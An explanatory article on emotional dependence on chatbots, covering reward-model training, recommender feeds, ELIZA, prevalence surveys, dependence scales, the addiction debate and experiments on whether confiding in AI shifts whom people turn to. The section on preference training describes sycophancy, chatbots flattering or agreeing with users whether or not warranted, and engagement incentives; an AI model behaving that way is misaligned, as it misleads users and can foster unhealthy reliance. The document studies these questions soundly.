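# Emotional dependence on chatbots and the expectation of approval from algorithms

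## Chatbots, recommendation feeds and how people relate to them

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program that answers in natural language. Most chatbots today run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. A person who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot needs it to manage their feelings, becomes distressed when it is unavailable and has difficulty limiting their use. A related concern is that someone who hears mostly agreement from software may come to expect approval, so that a neutral or critical response feels like a loss. Similar concerns arose earlier, when social media companies began ranking posts and counting likes.

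The chatbot use behind these concerns is often mundane. Someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email to a colleague and mentions that the argument has left them upset. The reply contains a draft and a few sentences saying that the frustration is understandable. The person feels better, writes a little more about the colleague, and gets more comfort. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* to argue that emotional support from AI commonly arises as a by-product of other tasks, much as friendships form between people who work together. Part of their evidence comes from a Reddit forum about AI companions, where many members had not set out to find one. This is evidence about how existing attachments began, but not about how often a request for help with an email leads to one. Presumably most such requests do not.

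### What companies build these systems to do

Companies built general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly for tasks like writing, coding and planning, though people may also use them for comfort. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold as friends, partners or characters, and their designers intend emotional engagement from the start. A recommender system, which does not converse with users, chooses and orders what they see on services like YouTube or Instagram, usually by predicting what they will click, watch or like.

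Developers optimise each of these systems, adjusting it until some measured quantity is as high as they can get it. For a general-purpose chatbot, that quantity is largely how well people rate its answers. Makers of companion chatbots want conversations that users will come back to, and operators of feeds want clicks, likes and viewing time. These goals overlap, because any company that runs a chatbot has a commercial reason to care about time spent, message volume and return visits, as Shi and colleagues point out.

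To train a chatbot on human ratings, developers generally start with a language model that has learned to continue text, have it produce two answers to the same request, and ask a person which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so people would pick an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, which can make it warm without anyone instructing it to be. If raters tend to prefer answers that take their side, training pushes the chatbot towards such answers. This is one source of sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted).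 Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) add in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the ratings typically come from brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on using the product for months.

A feed ranks posts using people's behaviour instead of ratings. When someone opens the app, the recommender system collects candidate posts and uses the past behaviour of this user and similar users to estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or fully view each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a comment for 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.45, so it appears higher in the feed,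 even if the comments are furious.

A recommendation feed selects from things other people made, and the likes a user gets on it also come from other people. A chatbot writes its reply for one user, so any approval in it comes from the program.

### ELIZA, television hosts and polite computer users

People responded socially to computers long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA. It searched a typed sentence for a keyword, applied a rule attached to that keyword, swapped the pronouns and returned the result. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA repeated her statement with "my" changed to "your". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase, such as an invitation to go on. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of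 Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' words back to them. This role suited the program because such a therapist can plausibly show no knowledge of the world.

Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began talking to the program and soon asked him to leave the room. Her reaction disturbed him, as did the view of some psychiatrists that such programs could provide therapy. The secretary's story is an anecdote from a book that warned against handing human roles to computers, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, it is a clear early example of someone with good reason to know better attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine, a habit called anthropomorphism.

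In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl wrote about radio and television hosts who spoke to the audience as if to a friend. Regular viewers came to feel that they knew the host, who knew nothing about them. Horton and Wohl called this parasocial interaction, and the term now covers one-sided bonds with media figures generally. Many researchers, including Kirk and colleagues, also apply it to chatbots. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because, unlike a television host, a chatbot replies to each user within seconds about the user's own life and may keep a memory of earlier conversations. The similarity is that the user confides in another party that, on the usual view, has nothing of its own at stake.

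The best experimental evidence from before chatbots shows that people are polite to computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had people use a computer and then rate its performance. Participants who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, just as people soften their opinion of a teacher when the teacher asks for it. Participants tended to deny that they would behave this way. The computers in the basic version of the experiment had no face or voice, only text on a screen, so it takes very little to trigger social habits. A user who thanks a chatbot or says goodbye to it is therefore not necessarily attached to it.

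### How many people use chatbots for comfort

The figures vary a great deal, mostly because they are shares of different things.

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults who were about to enter a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it was drawn from an online panel and consisted of people who had signed up for a study, so it may well include a higher share of keen AI users than the UK population.

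In the same survey, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% used AI specifically designed for companionship. These can't be shares of all adults, since only a third reported any emotional use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that took part in the research, includes a chart of the products used. Its caption says the chart covers only participants who reported some companionship use, and that they could name several products. If the percentages are shares of that group, about 22% of the whole sample had turned to a general-purpose chatbot and fewer than 2% to a companion product. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* gives the general-purpose share as nearly six in ten. Either way, companion products account for a small part of emotional use.

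*UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports a newer British survey, with data from December 2025. Among regular users of large language models, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, a broad category that includes asking for help with decisions. This figure covers only regular users, so comparing it with the earlier 33% can't show whether use has grown.

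For the United States, Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey by Stade and colleagues, in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. In the most recent large survey, *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts companionship at 4%. Since about half of American adults don't use chatbots, 10% of adults is about 20% of users, which is not far from the earlier 25%. The gap between Pew's 10% of adults and the British 33% is harder to explain. The British question was broader, since it included social interaction, and the two samples were obtained differently. Pew's figure is probably the more reliable one for the general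 population.

Counts of conversations give much lower figures. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at approximately 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. The figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which used automated analysis to class 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges prompted by an emotional or psychological need, such as a wish for advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection, or nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day. The share depends heavily on how broadly the category is defined. OpenAI's *How people are using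 ChatGPT* places 11% of use in a looser category, "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of conversations with Claude, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Over half of those conversations concerned health or careers and only 12% were about relationships, so this later figure does not mean that emotional use doubled in a year.

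A third of people can use chatbots for emotional reasons even if only 3% of conversations are emotional. Someone who has a hundred conversations in a year, three of them about a painful break-up, counts as an emotional user in a survey, but only 3% of their conversations count as emotional in a company's data. Company counts may also leave out some emotional conversations. Anthropic removed conversations centred on creating content before it counted the affective ones, so a request to draft a tense email could easily have been excluded as a writing task, even if it included two unhappy sentences.

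*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations with automated classifiers and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Most people in its samples used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways. Strong attachment appears to be even rarer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That would be about 1.2 million of the 810 million weekly users that eWeek reports.

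### How to read the studies

Phang and colleagues also found that people who use chatbots very heavily report more signs of dependence. Heavy use might cause dependence, but the same correlation would appear if people who already depend on the chatbot use it more, or if loneliness drives both.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning participants to groups at random. Researchers might ask half of them to talk to a chatbot every day and the other half, the control group, to do something else, then compare the groups after a month. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, loneliness and even traits that nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the assignment is the likely cause.

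Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. In a 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues randomly assigned each of 981 participants a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation. Participants chose how long to keep talking beyond the daily minimum, so any link between long use and poor well-being in that trial is a correlation. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to friendlier or more distant chatbots, and to emotional or political topics. Everyone talked to an AI, so without a control group that didn't, those comparisons cannot show whether people would have been better off not using one.

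Cohen's d is a common measure of the size of a difference between two groups. It is the average of one group minus the average of the other, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. For example, people might average 50 on a loneliness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of them score between 40 and 60. If the chatbot group ends the month at 52 and the control group at 50, d is 0.2. A randomly chosen chatbot user would then be lonelier than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rough guide for when nothing better is available.

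An average rise of two points in loneliness might mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one person in ten became lonelier by twenty points and the rest did not change. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because emotional use is spread so unevenly. Many chatbot studies also report differences in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a six-point difference can't be converted to Cohen's d without the standard deviation.

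In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from 0.01 to 0.11. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but even its upper end is little more than half of the 0.2 standard deviations that Cohen called a small effect.

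## What counts as emotional dependence, and how it is measured

Researchers have had standard questionnaires for loneliness and depression for decades, but dependence on a chatbot is a much newer idea, and research teams have measured quite different things under that name. Emotional dependence consists of need, distress and difficulty limiting use. These all come in degrees, so no sharp line separates a dependent user from someone who simply likes talking to a chatbot.

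### Frequent use, companionship, attachment and addiction

Time spent is easy to record but is a poor guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing distress. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, surveyed 687 Chinese college students and found a correlation of only 0.20 between how often they used chatbots and how bad they felt when they couldn't use one. The two measures therefore had only 4% of their variation in common (0.20 squared).

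Companionship is the company a person gets from a chatbot. People can enjoy it without needing it, and not mind when the chatbot is unavailable.

Attachment is a stronger bond. Psychologists developed the idea largely by watching small children with their parents. It has four functions. The child tries to stay near the parent (proximity seeking), runs to the parent when frightened (safe haven), explores more boldly when the parent is nearby (secure base) and protests when the parent leaves (separation distress). *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues built a scale for attachment to AI on the same four functions. An attached user might keep the app open all day, turn to it after bad news, attempt something daunting because they can talk it over afterwards, and miss it when the service is down.

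Dependence overlaps with attachment, since both involve seeking comfort and feeling distress at separation. But an attachment figure can also be a secure base, which gives a person the confidence to act on their own. Someone who feels braver walking into a job interview after a pep talk from a chatbot is using it as a secure base, while someone who can't walk in without messaging it first is dependent on it. Attachment is also a bond with a particular figure, whereas a dependent person might be just as well served by any chatbot that replies kindly.

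Problematic use is use that a person cannot control, that crowds out other parts of life, or that continues despite harm. It need not involve feelings about the chatbot. For example, a student might stay up until three in the morning asking it history questions and miss class. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reserves the word addiction for a more severe and persistent pattern. The core criteria for addiction are loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal (feeling bad without it), and continued use despite negative consequences.

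Vasiliu arranges problematic use, dependence and addiction in a pyramid, from bottom to top, with each level including the one below. The pyramid does not fit Vasiliu's own definitions very well, because problematic use involves impaired functioning or distress, while a dependent person need not have any well-defined impairment. Someone could therefore be dependent without reaching the bottom level. It is probably better to treat dependence and problematic use as separate properties that often occur together.

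### Three hard cases

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for an hour every night, and when the service goes down he calmly reads a book instead. He is a heavy user and may enjoy the company, but he isn't dependent. One outage is a weak test, though. If he stayed calm only because he had a second chatbot on his phone, he may depend on chatbots without being attached to any one of them.

A woman might use a chatbot only about once a week, after quarrelling with her partner, but be unable to settle the quarrel until she has talked it through with the chatbot. Nobody looking at usage data would notice her. But she needs the chatbot to manage a particular feeling, and if an outage would leave her upset for days, she also shows distress at losing access. Whether she has difficulty limiting her use is harder to tell, because she uses it so little. A sensible test is whether she could leave the chatbot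 out of the next quarrel if she decided to. If she couldn't, she is dependent, though only in one part of her life.

A housebound person with no one else to talk to is harder to classify. They need the chatbot because they have no alternative, and an outage will distress them. Someone whose only telephone line went dead would be distressed too, and we wouldn't conclude anything about their self-control. We can't know whether this person has difficulty limiting their use until they have an alternative. If a neighbour began to visit and the person used the chatbot less, it had been a substitute for company. If they sent the neighbour away to get back to the chatbot, that would look much more like dependence. In either case, they would have had the same high score on a questionnaire filled in before the neighbour appeared.

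### How a scale produces a number

Most studies measure dependence with a scale, a list of statements that people rate by how much they agree. Researchers add up or average the ratings. To decide which statements belong together, they use factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together from person to person.

According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it ran a month-long trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Phang and colleagues also analysed this trial, which had 981 participants. As Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the team reworded the "craving" part of the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns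 dependence on other people, to refer to a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their distress at separation from the chatbot and their sense of needing it. An invented example of such a statement is "I feel uneasy when I can't talk to the chatbot." The team measured compulsive use with a separate scale, so the dependence score leaves out most of what "difficulty limiting use" means.

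After one week, the mean dependence score was 1.45, with a standard deviation of 0.73. The lowest possible score is 1, so the mean was about 11% of the way up the scale. The standard deviation is larger than the distance between the mean and the lowest score, so the scores must be lopsided, with many people at or near 1 and fewer well above it. For example, if 67 people in 100 scored 1, 23 scored 2, eight scored 3 and two scored 4, the mean would be 1.45 and the standard deviation 0.73.

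Many other distributions are possible, but the mean and standard deviation limit how many participants could have been highly dependent. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, the share of people who score at least k points above the mean is at most s² / (s² + k²), where s is the standard deviation. A score of 4 is 2.55 points above the mean of 1.45, so fewer than 8% of participants could have scored 4 or more, and the real share was probably much lower.

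So the average participant reported hardly any dependence. This is unsurprising, since participants were paid to chat for at least five minutes a day and had done so for a week. The mean is a poor guide to people who have confided in the same chatbot every night for two years, and a few such people in the sample would barely change it.

The 20-item Conversational AI Dependence Scale came out of addiction research. Chen, Wang and colleagues interviewed 31 students who had rated their own dependence at 8 or 9 out of 9, drew on existing questionnaires about phones, games and social media, and wrote 51 statements. One of those older questionnaires, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, includes the item "I increasingly crave using social media", which gives an idea of the style. After testing the 51 statements on 547 students, they kept 20, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to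 6 (completely agree). These fell into four dimensions:

- **Uncontrollability:** frequent use that the person has trouble controlling, including a need for more of it over time.
- **Withdrawal symptoms:** unpleasant feelings when a network problem, a time limit or a server crash prevents use.
- **Mood modification:** feeling better as a result of using the chatbot.
- **Negative impact:** conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining social competence.

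Mood modification by itself is an odd thing to count towards dependence. The man who chats every night and doesn't mind an outage would gain points simply because the conversations cheer him up. The total score is also a weak measure of emotional closeness. The team drafted five statements on "virtual intimacy", but the final scale has no separate dimension for it. A student who panics before a deadline because the chatbot is down could score high without ever telling it anything personal.

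The Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale is shorter. Its eight items cover excessive trust in a chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without access. Respondents rate each item on a seven-point scale, and the ratings add up to a single score. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on the scale, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for background and field of study. They found no significant link with depressive symptoms.

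This scale has no clinical cut-off, a score above which a person counts as dependent. Researchers usually set cut-offs by comparing questionnaire scores with clinicians' independent diagnoses. Barrios and colleagues screened for depression with a two-question test. Its threshold is 3 points out of 6 because earlier research had found that this score identifies about 83% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in about 92% of those without it. Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis of chatbot dependence, so researchers can't yet set a cut-off for it this way. A student who scores 40 reports more dependence than one who scores 25, but neither score can be used to classify a student as dependent.

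Chen, Xue and colleagues aimed to measure people's emotional bond with AI without assuming that it is healthy or harmful. They interviewed 52 people who had emotional relationships with AI, 35 of whom described the relationship as romantic. They asked participants, among other things, how it would feel if the AI's chat history were erased and it no longer remembered them. The team used the interviews to write a questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory, and tested it on 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items cover emotional realism (the sense that the AI cares, even when the user knows it is a program), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

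Of the inventory's four factors, only separation anxiety is close to dependence as the other scales measure it. A person could feel that a chatbot is a sincere and loving partner, score high on the other three factors, and still cope well without it for a week. Researchers can therefore use the inventory to help distinguish people who are fond of a chatbot from people who can't do without it, if they report the four scores separately.

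### Inconsistent definitions and one-off surveys

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often use "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" interchangeably. One 2025 paper in the review treats AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year holds that dependence generally doesn't reach the severity of addiction. Several papers define none of their terms, and one presented as a study of "reliance" is about emotional bonds.

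Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by what their questions covered, regardless of the researchers' labels. Some studies measured compulsive use on the model of addiction. Others measured cognitive reliance, such as leaving one's thinking or coursework to a chatbot, and others measured emotional dependence. A finding that "AI dependence" is associated with poor grades may therefore come from a scale about homework, and such a finding is not evidence about people who use a chatbot for comfort.

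Most of the 37 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned people only once, and almost all relied on surveys. Twenty used college or university students, and 17 took place in China. One-off surveys make it hard to tell cause from effect. They also can't observe tolerance or relapse, because these are changes over time; researchers can only ask people whether they remember needing more and more, or trying to stop and failing. The search ended in July 2025, so the review misses a year or more of newer work.

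Loose definitions also produce very different estimates of how common dependence is. Vasiliu counts at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. One study of Chinese adolescents found that 17% were dependent on AI at the start and 24% a semester later, while a survey of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates found addictive patterns in 33%. It is hard to believe that a third of any student body has something like an addiction to chatbots. The thresholds are probably low enough to include many students who use chatbots a lot and feel uneasy about it.

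### The dispute over addiction

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes a disorder of chatbot use. ICD-11 does include gaming disorder, which requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities and continues despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots produce something comparable.

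Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that people can become addicted to chatbots. They searched 14 Reddit forums for accounts of addictive chatbot use and analysed 334 posts and comments, of which 197 described symptoms. They compared these symptoms with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. Of these 197 posts and comments, 55% described salience (the chatbot dominated their thoughts or behaviour), 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. The symptoms they list do not include tolerance, the sixth component. One person kept reinstalling the app after deleting it and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else.

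These accounts describe real distress, but the method was almost certain to find signs of addiction. The team searched for words like "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", kept posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, and used Griffiths' components to guide how they coded symptoms. The study shows what people mean when they call themselves addicted to a chatbot, but not how common the problem is or whether a clinician would agree.

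Many of the cases were also not primarily about emotional dependence. In 125 cases, the largest group, people were absorbed in fictional roleplay. In another 86, they had a strong emotional attachment to a chatbot, and in 13 they couldn't stop asking it questions.

A second analysis of Reddit posts, covering 318 posts by teenagers, reported all six components, including tolerance, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. The two studies agree less than they appear to, because they define salience differently. In the teenage study, it meant a deepening emotional attachment to the bots in place of people, whereas Shen and colleagues used it for an activity that dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour.

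Impram, Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in a 2026 review of 12 studies of people's connections with robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they accept these connections can be personally meaningful, but find that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead place people's involvement on a wide spectrum.

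The best reply from those who see dependence as an addiction is that a lack of clinical studies doesn't show there is no problem. Critics had complained that nobody had documented real impairment, but Shen and colleagues can point to people who neglected schoolwork and repeatedly failed to quit. They also argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed does harm, and that psychiatrists still debate gaming disorder even though ICD-11 recognises it. Some psychiatrists are sympathetic. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose a behavioural addiction framework for intensive chatbot use, though their paper is a viewpoint article drawing on early clinical observations.

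The sceptics can answer that loneliness, depression or compulsive daydreaming might both drive the chatbot use and cause the missed schoolwork. In the Reddit study, 22 of the roleplay cases involved existing trouble with daydreaming. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, all modelled on the same idol. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and drop romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days while still using the chatbot. This is a single case with a short follow-up, but it fits poorly with the idea that the chatbot itself was addictive.

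Sceptics about attachment to chatbots have to account for how close some users feel to them. In one study, Replika users rated their AI companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, and an article from Harvard describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" that arguably exceed human partners in some respects. Closeness is only part of attachment, though. A convincing study would also have to show that the chatbot serves as a secure base, for instance that people take on more in their offline lives because they can return to it.

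The sceptics seem right that nobody has yet established a distinct disorder. That would take clinical assessments of the same people over many months, accounting for depression and other compulsive internet use. But a person can need a chatbot, suffer without it and struggle to cut down whether or not psychiatrists classify this as an addiction.

### OpenAI's estimate

The best-known prevalence figure comes from company data rather than a questionnaire. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to problematic use than to what psychologists mean by attachment.

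To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the signs of emotional reliance, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and used a detection system to flag real user conversations that matched. The company calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change significantly as its methods improve.

Over-attachment is rare, which makes it difficult for any such system to measure. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are really over-attached. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 800 people correctly and 700 by mistake. That is 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and almost half of them are false alarms. Now suppose that 3,000 in a million are over-attached and the system catches half of them with no false alarms. It will again flag 0.15% of users. OpenAI says that it tolerates some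 false positives in order to catch more real cases, but it gives no error rates for the estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

Even a very accurate system would miss some dependent users, because it works from what people type. The woman who needs a chatbot to settle her quarrels may write only about her partner. Distress during an outage happens when there is no conversation to analyse. The housebound person might not qualify either, since the chatbot isn't displacing any relationships. The figure also covers a single week, so the share of people who show these signs at some point in a year could be considerably higher. It covers only ChatGPT and leaves out the companion products whose users deliberately seek a relationship.

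OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. A later OpenAI post on recognising risks that become clear only over time covers self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. The 0.15% figure therefore describes ChatGPT's users in October 2025, when GPT-5 was the default model.

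## How dependence on a chatbot forms

Few people set out to depend on a chatbot. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues describe how dependence could develop gradually. Someone using a chatbot for a task ends up talking about their feelings. The chatbot is available at any hour, and confiding in it carries little social risk. The user feels understood, comes to think AI can offer more, and turns to it sooner next time.

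Dependence on a chatbot can form through path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar choices more likely later. Similarly, if a colleague responds warmly when you mention a personal problem, you are more likely to go back to that colleague with the next one, and over time you may confide less in other people.

Experiments support parts of this account. Even one conversation can raise people's opinion of AI support, and a month of personal conversations changes whom they say they would turn to. It is much less clear that either change leads to dependence.

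### Emotional talk that starts with a task

The Reddit evidence for the first step has weaknesses. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a forum with more than 27,000 members and found that relationships with AI often grew out of practical use. But the researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, and members may well prefer a story about falling for ChatGPT by accident to one about downloading a companion app on purpose. The researchers also used a language model to label the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

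The month-long trial that OpenAI ran with MIT gives a better idea of how often people bring up emotional topics unprompted. Each day, some participants received a personal topic to discuss with ChatGPT, some received a non-personal one, and the rest could talk about anything. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the conversations by topic. Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the free-choice group and almost none in the non-personal group.

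When participants chose their own topics, about one conversation in ten was emotional, compared with roughly 3% in company data. The share may have been higher because participants had to find something to talk about for five minutes every day, and researchers regularly asked them how lonely they were.

Practical conversations can also become more personal as they go on. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else. It had not studied whether such conversations lead to dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reports emotional effects from general-purpose chatbots even though very few participants used them for companionship.

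### Availability and low social risk

People often want support when nobody is free to give it, such as late at night or just after a quarrel with the person they would normally talk to. Even when a friend is available, admitting to a problem can be embarrassing or burden the friend. Shi and colleagues argue that a chatbot removes both obstacles, so someone who opens it for information can easily end up confiding in it.

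Experiments suggest that fear of judgement matters a good deal when people choose between confiding in an AI and confiding in a person. In three studies, 1,894 people recalled a recent emotional experience and rated what it would be like to share it with each. On seven-point scales, they expected the AI to be 1.3 points less judgemental than the person but 0.8 points less supportive. Between 63% and 76% of participants in each study chose the AI. Those who chose it thought it much less judgemental than a person, while those who chose a person saw no real difference in judgement and expected far more support from a human.

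However, the human in that comparison was a stranger, and a chatbot may feel safer than a stranger but no better than a friend. The OpenAI and MIT trial asked participants whom they would talk to about personal issues, without specifying a stranger. Participants could choose more than one answer, and at the start 82% chose a human and only 25% chose AI.

People will confide in a chatbot even if it isn't especially warm. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort sharing personal thoughts with the AI at an average of 68 out of 100 across all versions, including deliberately cold ones. The friendlier versions scored only 2.5 points higher than the colder ones, so most of the comfort probably comes from talking to a machine at all.

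### Feeling understood and choosing again

In two of their experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss the experience by text for five minutes with either a chatbot or another participant, regardless of which they had wanted. The chatbot and the human listener both had instructions to be supportive, and everyone knew which they were talking to.

After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher, out of seven, than they had expected. This included people who had asked for a human. That group now rated AI support as highly as people who preferred AI had rated it before the conversation. People who had asked for a human and got one found the conversation 0.7 points less supportive than they had hoped.

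The human listeners in this comparison were strangers rather than friends, and they wrote only about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. Feeling understood also depended on which kind of listener people had wanted. The AI got clearly better ratings than human listeners only from people who had chosen AI, although a language model rated the AI's replies to them as no more empathetic than its replies to everyone else.

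The researchers then asked whom participants would want to talk to next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. They conclude that people tend to return to whichever source of support they have just used.

The participants' first choices suggest that most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, not from people drawn towards AI by talking to one. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to the AI, it barely changed, from 68% to 70%. Those who talked to a stranger also found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected. Path dependence therefore seems to work towards people as well as towards AI, at least over five minutes. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so small changes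 don't mean much, but the fall of about 17 points is not small.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users of AI companions who were further along, some of whom turned to them more and more for support, reassurance and help with personal difficulties. Those who became dependent often grew attached as well, particularly as conversations became more intimate. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This person may have turned to the chatbot because they already had no one else to confide in, whereas others have friends but confide in them less after a chatbot pleasantly surprises them.

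### A month of personal conversations

A preference expressed straight after a conversation might fade by the next day. The main evidence for a longer-lasting shift is a reanalysis of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Participants said at the start and end of the 28 days whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned topics | Chose AI, start → end | Chose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
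| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues report that in the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the share choosing a human fell by about an eighth and the share choosing AI rose by more than a third.

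The shares add up to more than 100% because people could tick several options. Many presumably added AI to their choices without dropping humans. After a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, 72% of the group still chose a human.

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day, but its members' preferences barely changed, so familiarity with the product can't explain the shift in the personal group. The free-choice group moved almost as far towards AI as the personal group, even though only a tenth of its conversations were about emotional support. Perhaps a small amount of emotional conversation is enough to produce the shift, or perhaps talking about anything of personal interest has the same effect. The free-choice group's preference for humans declined less than the personal group's, and the decline did not differ significantly from that of the non-personal group.

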